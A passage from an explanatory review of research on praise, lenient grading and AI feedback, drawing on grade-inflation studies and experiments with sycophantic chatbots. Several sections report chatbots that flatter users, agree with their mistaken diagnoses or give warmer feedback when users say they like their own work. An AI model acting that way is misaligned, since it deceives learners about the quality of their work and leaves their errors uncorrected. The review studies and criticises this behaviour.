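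Later work partly supports this. In *Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022), 202 children copied a straight line in virtual reality. They could see the line but not their own drawing, and a signal after each attempt showed whether they had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well!", "You did incredibly well!" or nothing about the performance. The researchers measured how much the children varied their movements after a failure, as a sign that they were trying new strategies.

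Modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to explore more than no praise did, but it led those with higher self-esteem to explore less. Inflated praise didn't have the same effect on children with lower self-esteem. This fits the earlier finding that modest praise suits them better, but the effects were small, and the task was too short to test learning.

*When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), an observational study of 120 Dutch parents and their children, found that more inflated praise from parents predicted lower self-esteem in the children over time. The cause is hard to establish because adults also give more inflated praise to children who already seem unsure of themselves.

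Praise can also suggest that the teacher expected little. In *You did incredibly well!* (2023), children compared pupils who had received different praise from a teacher. About 79% judged a pupil who received inflated praise to be less smart than one who received modest praise, and 83% thought the first pupil had worked harder. Even a pupil who received modest praise seemed less smart to 76% of the children than one who received none. These children were judging other pupils, which may explain why those in the drawing experiment, who had no other child's note to compare with their own, didn't reach the same conclusion about themselves.

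### Criticism with high expectations

Teachers can avoid discouraging students without softening their criticism. Psychologists have tested *wise feedback*, which combines full criticism with a statement that the teacher has high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them.

In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), Cohen, Steele and Ross gave Black and White students at an American university critical feedback on a piece of writing. When the criticism came alone, Black students were less motivated than White students and more likely to think the reviewer was biased. When the reviewer also told students that the standards were high and that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students. This combination worked better than softening the criticism with praise for the student's performance.

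Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues tested the idea in classrooms in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014). Teachers wrote critical comments on seventh-graders' essays, and the researchers then attached one of two notes to each essay. One note said the teacher had made the comments because of high expectations and confidence that the pupil could meet them. The other said only that the comments were feedback on the paper. The teachers didn't know which pupil got which note.

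The wise note raised the share of Black pupils who handed in a revision from fewer than one in five to about seven in ten. White pupils were already much more likely to revise, and their share rose less. In a second experiment, the note improved the quality of the final drafts, again mainly for Black pupils.

Each of these experiments had only 44 pupils. Dividing them by race and by the note they received left about a dozen in each group, so the true effect could be far smaller than the one the researchers found. The effect may also depend on why pupils distrust criticism, because it was strongest among Black pupils who trusted their school least.

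Even so, wise feedback usefully separates assurance about what the student can do next from the assessment of the draft, which stays as critical as before. The Reformation student's teacher could give the essay a 9 and still write that she expects a much better second draft and believes the student can produce it.

### When praise keeps people going

The case for positive feedback is better for beginners than for people who are already committed to a skill. Someone who has just started to learn French may be wondering whether to continue at all, and early success is relevant evidence. An advanced student has usually settled that question and wants to know what to fix. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (2012), Finkelstein and Fishbach found that students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in a teacher who would point out their mistakes. (That is a preference, though,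 and students may prefer feedback that doesn't help them most.)

Meyer and colleagues describe the evidence on praise as mixed. Praise can strengthen motivation and commitment to a goal when it recognises effort, a good strategy or progress. It can reduce engagement when it implies that the student has already reached the goal, as feedback intervention theory would predict. Criticism also has risks. One study presented at their meeting found that negative feedback lowered students' confidence in their abilities and made them feel threatened, and that the students did not use it.

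Feedback can praise progress without overrating the work. "Your opening is much clearer than last time" can be true and still encourage a beginner. Inflated praise has an advantage only when no truthful feedback would keep the student going.

### What carries over to AI

The findings about explanation should apply to AI fairly well, because an explanation is useful whoever writes it. The comment "Cologne was full of printers and stayed Catholic" gives the student the same problem to solve whether it comes from her teacher or a chatbot. Wisniewski and colleagues found no clear difference in effectiveness between spoken, written and video, audio or computer-assisted feedback. Educational software also produced an average effect (0.44) close to that of feedback in their controlled studies (0.42). Most AI comments on the weakest answers in the Spanish computer science course missed the student's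 misconception. Such comments should lose much of their value because, like "right or wrong" feedback, they don't explain the mistake.

The student still has to use the explanation, and whether they do may depend partly on who gives it. Meyer and colleagues note that many students ignore feedback, and that recent studies suggest students judge its quality partly by the credibility of its source. They add that there is little evidence that these perceptions predict what students later learn.

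Findings about praise are much harder to transfer to AI feedback. The children in the drawing experiment believed that a professional painter had studied their work. Pupils can read low expectations into a teacher's praise because they assume that she knows the class and chooses her words for each child. A chatbot that praises nearly everyone gives them little reason to infer low expectations. However, Tan and colleagues found that models wrote more encouraging comments about the same essays when the student was described as having a learning disability or little motivation, and pupils who noticed this pattern might draw that inference.

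Wise feedback depends even more on who gives it. A teacher who has read a student's work all year has grounds for saying the student can do better, while a chatbot that has seen one essay has almost none. If the chatbot adds the same assurance to every reply, the assurance is another uninformative compliment.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that learners may also find praise from AI less authentic. In that case, a chatbot's praise would encourage a beginner less than a teacher's, and might put less pressure on an anxious child. But a student who doesn't believe the praise still won't know what is wrong with her argument unless the chatbot tells her.

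## Studies of grade inflation and student outcomes

In the largest study of lenient grading, high school students with generous graders later scored slightly lower on tests and earned slightly less than similar students with stricter ones. Teachers who mainly made it easier to pass did less harm and helped some students graduate. This research is the closest thing to long-run evidence on inflated AI feedback, which is too new for anyone to have followed its users far into working life. But grades can get a student into university, unlike a chatbot's comments, so only some of these effects should carry over to AI.

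### How a lower bar changes effort

In the economic model of standards that Costrell (1994) and Betts (1998) developed, a school sets a single standard, such as a pass mark, and each student decides how hard to work. Students prefer to study less, all else equal, and are rewarded only if they meet the standard.

Suppose a school lowers its pass mark from 70 to 60. Ana would score 62 with little work and 72 if she studied hard. She used to study, but now she can pass without it. Ben can't score above 64 however hard he tries. He used to give up, but now he has a reason to work. Ana learns less and Ben learns more, so the overall effect depends on how many students are like each of them.

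Real schools have several bars, one for each letter grade. In *The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency*, Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten (2023) model students who care about the letter and not the exact mark. The mark depends on ability, effort and luck. With some simplifying assumptions, which Bowden and colleagues set out in a later appendix, the student's best level of effort is

effort = ability × V × r / (c × L)

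where r is how strongly effort raises the mark, c is the cost of effort and L is the range of luck. V is the combined value of the grade boundaries that the student could end up on either side of.

A more generous grading scale affects effort only through V. If it guarantees a student the C she used to work for, V falls and she works less. If it also puts an A within her reach, V may rise, because higher grades are worth more in the model. The model alone therefore can't show whether lenient grading helps or hurts.

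### Lenient teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland

Average grades in American high schools have risen by almost half a point on the four-point scale since the mid-1980s, but test scores haven't risen as much. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) compares students whose teachers graded more or less generously, using school records from Los Angeles for 2004 to 2013 and from Maryland for 2013 to 2023. The Maryland records also include college enrolment and earnings.

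High grades can come from a generous grader or from a good teacher. To separate the two, the researchers predicted each student's maths or English grade from her test score that year, her earlier grades and scores, her attendance and other records. A teacher's *average inflation* is how far her students' grades exceed these predictions on average. If two classes have the same scores and histories but one has an average grade of 2.3 and the other 2.0, the first teacher is 0.3 points more generous. *Pass-mark inflation* is how much more often a teacher passes students than their records predict.

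The researchers estimated each teacher's leniency from her other years of teaching, so that one unusual class couldn't distort both the measure and the results. When they checked the measures, leniency estimated from some years predicted the grades a teacher gave in another year almost exactly. Lenient teachers also didn't seem to get better students, judging by information left out of the original prediction, such as test scores from two years earlier. If a teacher looked lenient because she taught something that tests miss, such as how to work in groups, her students should have done better later, but they did worse.

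The table shows what happened when a student's maths and English teachers were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient for one year. Each estimate holds constant the other kind of leniency and the teachers' measured effectiveness. An asterisk marks results that are not clearly different from zero.

| Outcome | Average inflation, Los Angeles | Average inflation, Maryland | Pass-mark inflation, Los Angeles | Pass-mark inflation, Maryland |
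|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next maths test (SD) | -0.024 | +0.002* | -0.001* | -0.003* |
| Next English test (SD) | -0.021 | -0.008 | +0.003* | +0.001* |
| Repeating a year (percentage points) | +0.2* | -0.1 | -1.2 | -0.4 |
| Graduating within five years (percentage points) | -0.8 | -0.1 | +0.5* | +0.2 |
| In college one year after high school (percentage points) | no data | -0.6 | no data | +0.1* |
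| Annual earnings six years after high school | no data | -$145 | no data | +$4* |

The effects on learning are small. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the loss in Los Angeles is about a quarter of a mark. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at raising test scores raised maths scores by about five times that amount. Denning and colleagues found no maths effect in Maryland. They point out that Maryland tests high school students less often, but their estimate for Maryland is about as precise as the one for Los Angeles, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

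Pass-mark inflation had no visible effect on test scores, but it cut the number of students who repeated a year by about a tenth. Graduation rose mostly among students with below-median grades before high school, as the model predicts for students like Ben. Pass-mark inflation didn't lead to more college degrees overall. Students whose teachers inflated pass marks were more likely to start a two-year degree and less likely to finish a four-year one.

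Teachers who are lenient in one of these ways are often lenient in the other. The two measures had a correlation of 0.86 in Los Angeles, where failing grades were common. The estimated effects on graduation there were -0.8 and +0.5 percentage points, which together suggest that a teacher who was more lenient in both ways lowered the graduation rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

In Los Angeles, generous grading lowered later test scores about as much for students who had entered high school with above-median grades as for those with below-median grades. This counts against the idea that only top students work less when an A is easy to get. In Maryland, the fall in college enrolment was larger among weaker students (0.7 percentage points) than among stronger students (0.2).

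The researchers didn't observe how much anyone studied, but in both places, students of generous graders had slightly more absences and suspensions the following year, which fits the idea that these students put in less effort. Teachers weren't assigned at random, so some unmeasured difference between them may explain part of the results.

### What $213,872 means for one student

Denning and colleagues' most quoted result is that a teacher whose average grade inflation is one standard deviation higher reduces the combined lifetime earnings of each year's students by $213,872. A maths or English teacher in Maryland has about 92 students a year, so the loss is about $2,325 per student, or less than half a percent of lifetime earnings.

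The calculation starts from the finding that students with more generous teachers earned about 0.9% less, on average, in the first six years after they should have finished high school. The researchers applied this percentage to lifetime earnings with a present value of $522,000 and multiplied by 92. They then halved the result because the 0.9% reflects a maths teacher and an English teacher together.

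FutureEd's *New Evidence Highlights Potential Long-Term Costs of Grade Inflation* reported an earlier estimate of $160,000 and carries a correction that this was the loss for all of a teacher's students combined, not for each student.

The total also depends on the 0.9% loss lasting for a whole career. Dividing the researchers' yearly estimates by average earnings gives a loss of about 1.1% in each of the first three years, 0.8% in the sixth, 0.5% in the seventh and 0.1% in the eighth. The seventh- and eighth-year figures are not clearly different from zero and come from far fewer students, so the loss may be fading or those figures may be noisy. If the loss fades, the lifetime cost is much less than $2,325.

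Small losses from generous grading could add up over a student's many teachers. The study didn't test whether having several generous graders in a row does proportionally more damage, and students with a generous grader one year were hardly more likely to have one the next.

### Earlier studies of strict grading

Figlio and Lucas (2000; journal version 2004) had reached a similar conclusion about younger children in *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?* They used records from one Florida school district to compare the same pupils under stricter and more lenient teachers. According to NBER's summary, *School Style Can Raise Achievement*, elementary pupils with tough graders made greater gains in reading and maths and had fewer disciplinary problems. Strict grading helped high achievers most in low-achieving classes and low achievers most in high-achieving classes.

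This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the "strict" teachers in Figlio and Lucas's Florida study may have helped their pupils partly by teaching well. Figlio and Lucas called a teacher strict if her pupils had high test scores for the grades she gave them, but good teaching also raises test scores. When Denning and colleagues rebuilt this measure with their own data, it had a correlation of 0.76 with teachers' ability to raise test scores in Los Angeles and 0.67 in Maryland. The measure also did badly on the check for whether some teachers simply get better students.

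The same problem affects later work by Gershenson and colleagues on maths teachers in North Carolina, which used a nearly identical measure. According to LA School Report, the researchers found no sign that strict grading put students off school, and students with tougher graders had slightly fewer unexcused absences. In a 2019 dissertation, Mozenter used a measure closer to that of Denning and colleagues and found that lenient middle school teachers lowered later test scores but had no effect on longer-term outcomes.

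Strict grading can harm some students even when it raises learning. Betts and Grogger (2003), in *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement, Educational Attainment, and Entry-Level Earnings*, compared whole schools and found that test scores were higher where grading was tougher, especially among the best students. But tougher grading didn't lead students to stay in education longer, and it lowered high school graduation rates among Black and Hispanic students. This fits the model, in which a high bar makes some students work harder and leads others to drop out.

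### A statewide change in North Carolina

Starting in the 2015–16 school year, North Carolina lowered the score public high school students needed for an A from 93 to 90, and the score they needed to pass from 70 to 60. The change applied to everyone, so the results don't depend on which teachers chose to be lenient.

Bowden and colleagues studied the change using the birthday cut-off for starting kindergarten. Children born just before the cut-off usually start school a year earlier than those born just after it, so some students entered ninth grade under the old scale while others, only weeks younger, entered under the new one. The younger group is also the oldest in its class, which might itself affect outcomes, so the researchers subtracted the gap between students born just before and just after the cut-off in earlier years.

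The 2023 version reported that grades rose but achievement did not, and that students missed more school. Strong students accounted for all of the grade gains, and weak students for all of the extra absences. FutureEd's *Research Notes* concluded that lower standards hurt "already struggling students".

The revised estimates in the later appendix support a less tidy conclusion. They divide students into three groups by ability:

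| Effect of the new scale in ninth grade | All students | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average (four-point scale) | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Days absent | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.1 | 0.0 |

Grades now rise by similar amounts in all three groups. Absences increase most clearly in the middle group. The estimated increase for the weakest students is nearly as large, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero. Lenient grading still seems to have reduced attendance, but the evidence no longer shows that the weakest students were affected most.

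The average maths mark out of 100 fell by 1.7 points even as letter grades rose. Some students may have worked less once a 90 was enough for an A, but teachers may also have changed how they marked. Marks tend to bunch at grade boundaries, probably in part because teachers round up marks that fall just below them. A teacher might once have raised a 68 to a 70 so that a student could pass, but under the new scale a 68 was enough. The student would then get a lower mark for the same work. Rounding can't explain the extra absences, so they are better evidence about effort than the marks are.

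In the 2023 version, the new scale also widened the gap between strong and weak students on the ACT, a college entrance test. This result is harder to interpret because the state moved every high school student to the new scale at once, so by twelfth grade the comparison students had also spent an average of half of high school under it.

### Easy graders at the US Naval Academy

The study most relevant to AI feedback is *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), which uses US Naval Academy records from 1997 to 2017 to follow students from introductory courses into the next course in the same sequence. First-year students there can't choose their instructors and are assigned to them effectively at random.

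In some of these courses, a committee marks a common final exam, but each instructor decides the course grade. The exam shows how well an instructor's students learned the material, and the course grades show how generously she grades. The researchers could therefore estimate separately how good teaching and easy grading affect students' grades in the next course.

Students whose instructors raised exam scores did better in the next course, while students of easy graders did considerably worse. The comparison accounts for how well instructors prepared students for the exam, so the harm doesn't seem to come just from learning less of the syllabus. Insler and colleagues suggest that easy grades misled students about how difficult the subject was and how much work college required, so a student who got a B for little effort in one semester would plan on little effort in the next.

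The researchers didn't measure what students believed, so they infer this explanation from the pattern of results. The effect was stronger in subjects such as English, where the second course depends less on the content of the first, which makes missing content a less likely cause. In the three-semester calculus sequence, an easy grader in the most recent semester did the most harm, as one would expect if students gradually correct a false impression.

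Insler and colleagues also matched instructors to their ratings on Rate My Professors. The instructors students liked and considered easy were particularly harmful to later performance. An administrator who relied on student ratings could mistake these instructors for the best teachers. OpenAI similarly relied on users' approval when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### When a higher grade helps

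Evidence from Norway seems to point the other way. *The Value of a High School GPA* (Landaud, Maurin and colleagues, 2024) found that students who got higher grades by chance went on to earn more.

Norwegian high schools use a lottery to decide which subjects a student must take exams in. Consequently, two students with the same knowledge can have different grade averages. For example, a student with ten subjects might get a 5 in each of her best three exams and a 3 in each of her worst three. Her average combines ten teacher marks and three exam marks, so being examined in her best subjects instead of her worst would add six points across 13 marks and raise her average by about 0.46.

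Higher grades had little effect on how many years of higher education students completed, but they gave students a wider and better choice of programmes and persistently higher wages. In a related paper on the exam lottery, Landaud and colleagues found that luck also made students more likely to get their diploma. *The long shadow of high stakes exams* compared Finnish students just above and just below a grade boundary and also found that the higher grade raised earnings. The effect peaked around age 48, at between 1% and 5% of annual earnings. Better educational opportunities explained at most 60% of that gain.

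These findings are compatible with harm from lenient teachers. The Norwegian lottery changes a student's grade after she has done nearly all of her work, so it can have little effect on how much she studies, whereas a lenient teacher changes the reward for studying while there is still work to do. The lottery also gives the student an advantage over less lucky classmates of equal ability. If every student's average rose by 0.46, universities would still have the same number of places and would raise their cut-offs.

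Students of lenient teachers should also get some of this advantage, because their grades are higher than those of equally good students elsewhere. Denning and colleagues measured the earnings loss net of any such gain, so the damage from reduced learning or effort may be larger than their total.

### Differences between grades and AI feedback

The benefits of lenient grading come mostly from rules about what a grade allows a student to do. Owen, who studied how letter grades affect students, gives the example of a C instead of a C- in introductory economics, which can decide whether a student may major in the subject. A D instead of an F saves a student from retaking a class. A chatbot's verdict has no such effect, and the Reformation essay still gets a 9 from the teacher whatever the chatbot said about it. The evidence that leniency helps students graduate or earn more therefore does not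 support inflated AI feedback. Kind comments might still stop someone from giving up, but none of these studies tested that.

Some of the harm disappears as well. A student who knows that her teacher gives everyone an A can sensibly do less work, because the A will count anyway. Lenient grades can therefore reduce effort even when they fool nobody. A student who knows that a chatbot's praise is inflated has no such reason to relax, since she still has to satisfy her teacher. For private feedback, the harm depends much more on whether she believes it. (If a school uses AI marks as official grades, the stakes return and the grading studies apply much more directly.)

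The mechanism that Insler and colleagues propose is the most likely to carry over to chatbot feedback. A student can get a false idea of how much work a subject needs from any assessment she believes, even if it never appears on her transcript. If she gets a 15 from the chatbot and concludes that history essays take one evening, she will plan one evening for the next essay too. If she also stops revising before she understands why an earlier event didn't necessarily cause a later one, she will bring the same confusion to later work. Something similar happened to students of easy graders, but none of the studies described here tested it with chatbots.

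AI feedback could be more harmful than a lenient grade because it arrives while the student is deciding whether to keep working, whereas a grade usually arrives after the work is finished. She may also receive ten generous comments from a chatbot for every grade from her teacher. That grade may correct her within days, but how much it would help is uncertain. Easy course grades seem to have misled students at the Naval Academy even though they also took an exam that a committee marked.

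An AI marker that compresses its marks, giving strong and weak work similar grades, could weaken students' incentive to improve even if it is harsh on average. In the model of standards, students work because better work earns a better grade, and compression shrinks that reward. The grading studies measured teachers' generosity but not compression, so they don't estimate this effect.

These studies also can't be used to estimate the harm from AI leniency. FutureEd describes the generous teachers in Denning's study as giving grades at least 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale. The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested overrated the weakest essays by 1.15 points on a six-point scale, a much larger error relative to the range of marks. But the AI marks had no consequences, and the same models underrated the best essays, so scaling up the earnings loss to match the larger error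 would be meaningless.

A student can easily get a second opinion on a private draft from a friend, a teacher or another chatbot, though another chatbot will help less if it makes the same mistakes, as the AI reviewers of research papers often did. She can also choose which opinion to trust and keep asking chatbots until she gets an answer she likes, whereas first-year students at the Naval Academy had to accept the instructor they were given. If students like generous chatbots as much as they like generous instructors, many will end up relying on the ones that inflate their feedback most.

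## Experiments on flattering AI and the quality of people's work

In a small experiment, novices did much worse on a technical problem when their AI helper agreed with their mistakes. In a larger one, the level of flattery made no measurable difference to short emails. Unlike in the studies of grading, researchers set the leniency themselves in these experiments, so they could test directly whether it changes what people do. But people had the AI at hand while they worked, and none of the experiments seems to have tested whether lenient AI feedback leaves people less able to work alone.

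### Feedback on emails from four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different standing instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, correct errors directly and skip unnecessary praise. They told a mildly flattering version to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and a strongly flattering one never to say that the user was wrong. The unmodified version got none of these instructions.

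They first ran the four versions through standard tests. One repeated Sharma and colleagues' test of whether a model's comments change with the user's opinion of the text. When the user claimed to like the text, the unmodified model gave warmer feedback in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The bias that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 therefore persists in a much newer model, though this figure doesn't measure how much warmer the feedback became.

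In the writing study, 198 people in the United States each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the model, and made all the revisions themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 using the rubric for TOEFL, a test for learners of English, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

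| Version | Warmer feedback when the user likes the work | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Words added to emails | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 65.2% | 81.9% | 14.7 | +0.34 |
| Unmodified | 94.7% | 59.6% | 8.9 | +0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 91.6% | 44.7% | 6.7 | +0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 90.4% | 8.7% | 8.8 | +0.24 |

The objective version led people to add about 8 more words than the mildly flattering one did, but their emails weren't better. The four groups' average final scores, adjusted for the quality of the first draft, were within 0.05 points of each other.

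### Why flattery may not have mattered

The null result could be real. A complaint about headphones has a few obvious requirements, and Naveed and Fain gave every version of the AI a list of them, along with instructions to point out problems with clarity, tone and completeness. Even a flattering reply could mention that the email doesn't ask for a date, and the writer could then add one.

But the study could also have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the objective version's advantage over the unmodified one runs from -0.13 to +0.18 points. An advantage of 0.18 points would be more than half the size of the average improvement in emails, which was only 0.30 points.

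The task was probably too easy for most of the participants. It came from a test for people learning English, but English was the main language of 86% of the participants, and 64% called their writing advanced. If most first drafts were already good, better feedback could not have improved them much.

Exposure was also short, because the whole study took about 20 minutes. Participants had to ask for feedback at least twice, which partly prevented flattery from making them stop revising too early.

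The AI grader is another weak point. If GPT-5.6 Sol marks within a narrow range, as many models do, its scores would understate any real difference between the groups. Naveed and Fain didn't have people check the scores and acknowledge that automated judgements may miss some aspects of quality.

They also didn't measure how much criticism each version gave in the writing sessions. The warmth test can't substitute for that measurement, because it compares each version with itself. A version that praises everything lavishly could score low on it because it has little room to get warmer.

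The study is reasonable evidence against a large, immediate effect of flattery on easy writing tasks. But it can't show that the feedback helped, because no group revised without AI, and people may improve an email just by rereading it.

### Novices who start with the wrong diagnosis

Flattery did far more damage when people began with a mistaken idea. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew basic machine learning to fix two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, such as unbalanced data. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each.

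Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, which had the solutions, listed the student's likely misconceptions for the chatbot. One chatbot got no further instructions and usually corrected the mistakes. The researchers instructed the other to be sycophantic, so it supported the student's idea even when the list showed that the idea was wrong. When a question contained no misconception, an AI judge found no clear difference between the two chatbots in accuracy or in how much they validated the student.

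The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is higher when a program finds more of the cases it is meant to find and raises fewer false alarms. They set the broken program at 0% and a fully repaired one at 100%. On average, students got 49% of the way to a full repair with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the flattering one. The 5% isn't clearly different from no improvement.

The students' behaviour explains the gap fairly well. They asked about as many questions based on misconceptions with either chatbot and relied on its advice about as often. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the flattering chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know,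 I just follow the chatbot."

Corrections didn't always work either. Another student thought a program couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six features. The correcting chatbot said it was overfitting, but the student ignored this and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

Before and after using the chatbot, students also rated 12 statements about each program from -100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the flattering one had no clear effect on them. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ clearly between the chatbots, so the correcting one mostly changed how strongly students held their beliefs.

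### How far 24 students can take the argument

The sample of 24 students is small, but it gives more information than usual for its size because each student used both chatbots and could be compared with themselves. The test statistic that Bo and colleagues report implies a difference of about 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 17 to 72. Flattery very probably hurt performance in this setting, but the size of the effect could plausibly be anywhere in that range. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

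The design is a bigger problem than the sample size. The researchers encouraged students to open with their own hypotheses, which gave the flattering chatbot more mistakes to agree with than usual. The correcting chatbot also had more information than an ordinary one would, because its list of misconceptions came from a model that had been given the answers. Bo and colleagues accept that this may have amplified the effect. The gap between two ordinary commercial chatbots would probably be smaller.

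Flattery may hurt mainly by confirming a false belief about what needs fixing, which would explain why the results for emails and programs differ. A person writing to a shop usually knows what the email is for. The Reformation student is closer to the novice programmers, because her whole argument rests on a mistake that a chatbot could confirm.

A much larger experiment gives a more favourable picture of ordinary chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or splitting money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

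The ordinary chatbot was already flattering: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Compared with no chat, it still improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on problems with a correct answer. Across all 30 decisions, it also brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them apart. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chat.

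Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it. A user who knows roughly how much a chatbot flatters her can discount its praise, as the British essay writers did with kind comments from strangers, but more flattery than she expects will mislead her. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others did, which fits this explanation.

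On this evidence, extra flattery mainly deprives people of help. With the more flattering chatbot, people's decisions were roughly as good as they would have been without AI, and the novices' programs ended close to where they started. Some of those novices might have found an error alone, though, so the flattering chatbot may have left them worse off than having no chatbot. Both experiments also concern advice on a problem, which doesn't always involve a draft that the chatbot could overpraise, as with a decision about a tax bill.

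### What people like and what is accurate

The title of Naveed and Fain's paper refers to a conflict between accuracy and approval. In a separate study, 200 other people discussed three contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the same four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the unmodified version.

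After several rounds of challenges from a simulated user, the same version still gave the correct answer most often, at 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model and 9% for the strongly flattering one. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, so the difference came from resistance to pressure rather than greater knowledge.

A developer who chose among these versions by user ratings would reject the most reliable one. OpenAI described roughly this mistake after its GPT-4o update. But the study measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. It also didn't measure how satisfied the email writers were with their feedback.

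People may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its corrections, because its instructions were to be brief and leave out praise as well as to disagree. No version in the study combined the same accuracy with a warmer tone.

Making a chatbot more flattering than usual doesn't seem to make people rate it higher. People rated neither of Naveed and Fain's flattering versions clearly higher than the unmodified model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, a larger difference than flattery made.

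Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people asking about personal conflicts trusted and preferred flattering models. They often called these models fair and honest, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. As Conlon and Schwardmann describe it, the study compared flattering models with a model prompted to avoid flattery. Such a model is closer to Naveed and Fain's objective version than to an ordinary chatbot.

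Together, the results suggest that people's approval of a model rises as it goes from critical to ordinarily agreeable, then levels off. If so, companies would have little reason to make their chatbots more flattering, but they would lose approval by making them stricter, even though students with weak drafts need stricter feedback.

Users can't easily correct the problem by choosing a better chatbot, because many don't notice the difference. Only 7 of the 24 students in Bo and colleagues' study described a difference related to flattery. Another 5 noticed something else, such as formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. As a group, the students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, despite the large gap in results. One student who had done worse with the flattering chatbot blamed the quality of their own questions.

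The participants used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes and weren't warned that the two differed, so longer use might make the flattery easier to spot. But some of the Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery had tested it with work whose quality they already knew, which a novice can't easily do.

### When people think a machine wrote the feedback

People may also work differently depending on who they think is giving the feedback, regardless of what it says. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 beginners took a tutorial on making pictures with code and received feedback after each of its four parts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback using the same template and mix of encouragement and correction. It tailored the comments to each person's code, so they were equivalent but not identical.

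One group learned that the feedback came from AI and got it after 5 seconds. A second group got AI-labelled feedback after 60 seconds. A third also waited 60 seconds but was told that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the label, and comparing the first and second isolates the effect of the delay.

People who believed their assistant was human spent 28% longer on each part than people who waited equally long for AI feedback, about 16 minutes compared with 12 (*d* = 0.61). So people put in less effort when they thought the feedback came from AI, at least in this comparison. But the difference didn't meet the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. The people who believed their assistant was human also didn't write clearly longer or more complex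 programs.

A more serious difficulty is that the main comparison leaves out the 23 of 50 people in the human-label group who didn't believe the label. Those 23 spent 0.70 SD less time than the AI group, while the 27 who believed it spent 0.61 SD more. Weighted by subgroup size, the overall difference is 0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70, or about 0.01 SD, so telling people that a human wrote the feedback made almost no difference to the time they spent.

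Leaving people out in this way undoes much of the benefit of random assignment. Morris and Maes asked about belief only after the tutorial, so people who had enjoyed it and worked hard may have been readier to believe that a person had read their code. The researchers found no differences between believers and disbelievers in age, experience or attitudes beforehand, but a difference could still have arisen during the tutorial. They suggest that a human label people don't believe may be worse than an honest AI label. That would matter to teachers who send AI-written comments under their own names, but the idea needs a direct test.

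The evidence for an effect of delay is stronger. People who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than those who got it almost immediately (*d* = 0.55), and this result passed the stricter threshold. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause gave people time to reflect.

### Why comparisons with teachers can mislead

Studies that compare AI feedback with a teacher's feedback usually vary several things at once. The comments differ in wording and leniency, students know who wrote them, and the AI's comments arrive in seconds while the teacher's may take a week. If students revise less after AI feedback, any of these differences could be the reason.

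*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomised experiment, found that AI and teacher feedback improved students' revised essays about equally, within a margin of 0.35 SD. Students who got the teacher's feedback had higher intrinsic motivation, and their sense of connection to the source statistically accounted for the difference. The comparison can't show whether the AI's comments were less motivating in themselves or whether the same comments would have motivated students more with the teacher's name on them.

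The confusion can hide harm as well as create the appearance of it. In Tong and colleagues' field experiment, the AI feedback raised employees' performance, while the AI label lowered it. A company that only compared openly labelled AI feedback with managers' feedback would have seen a gain of around 7%, but not the two opposing effects behind it.

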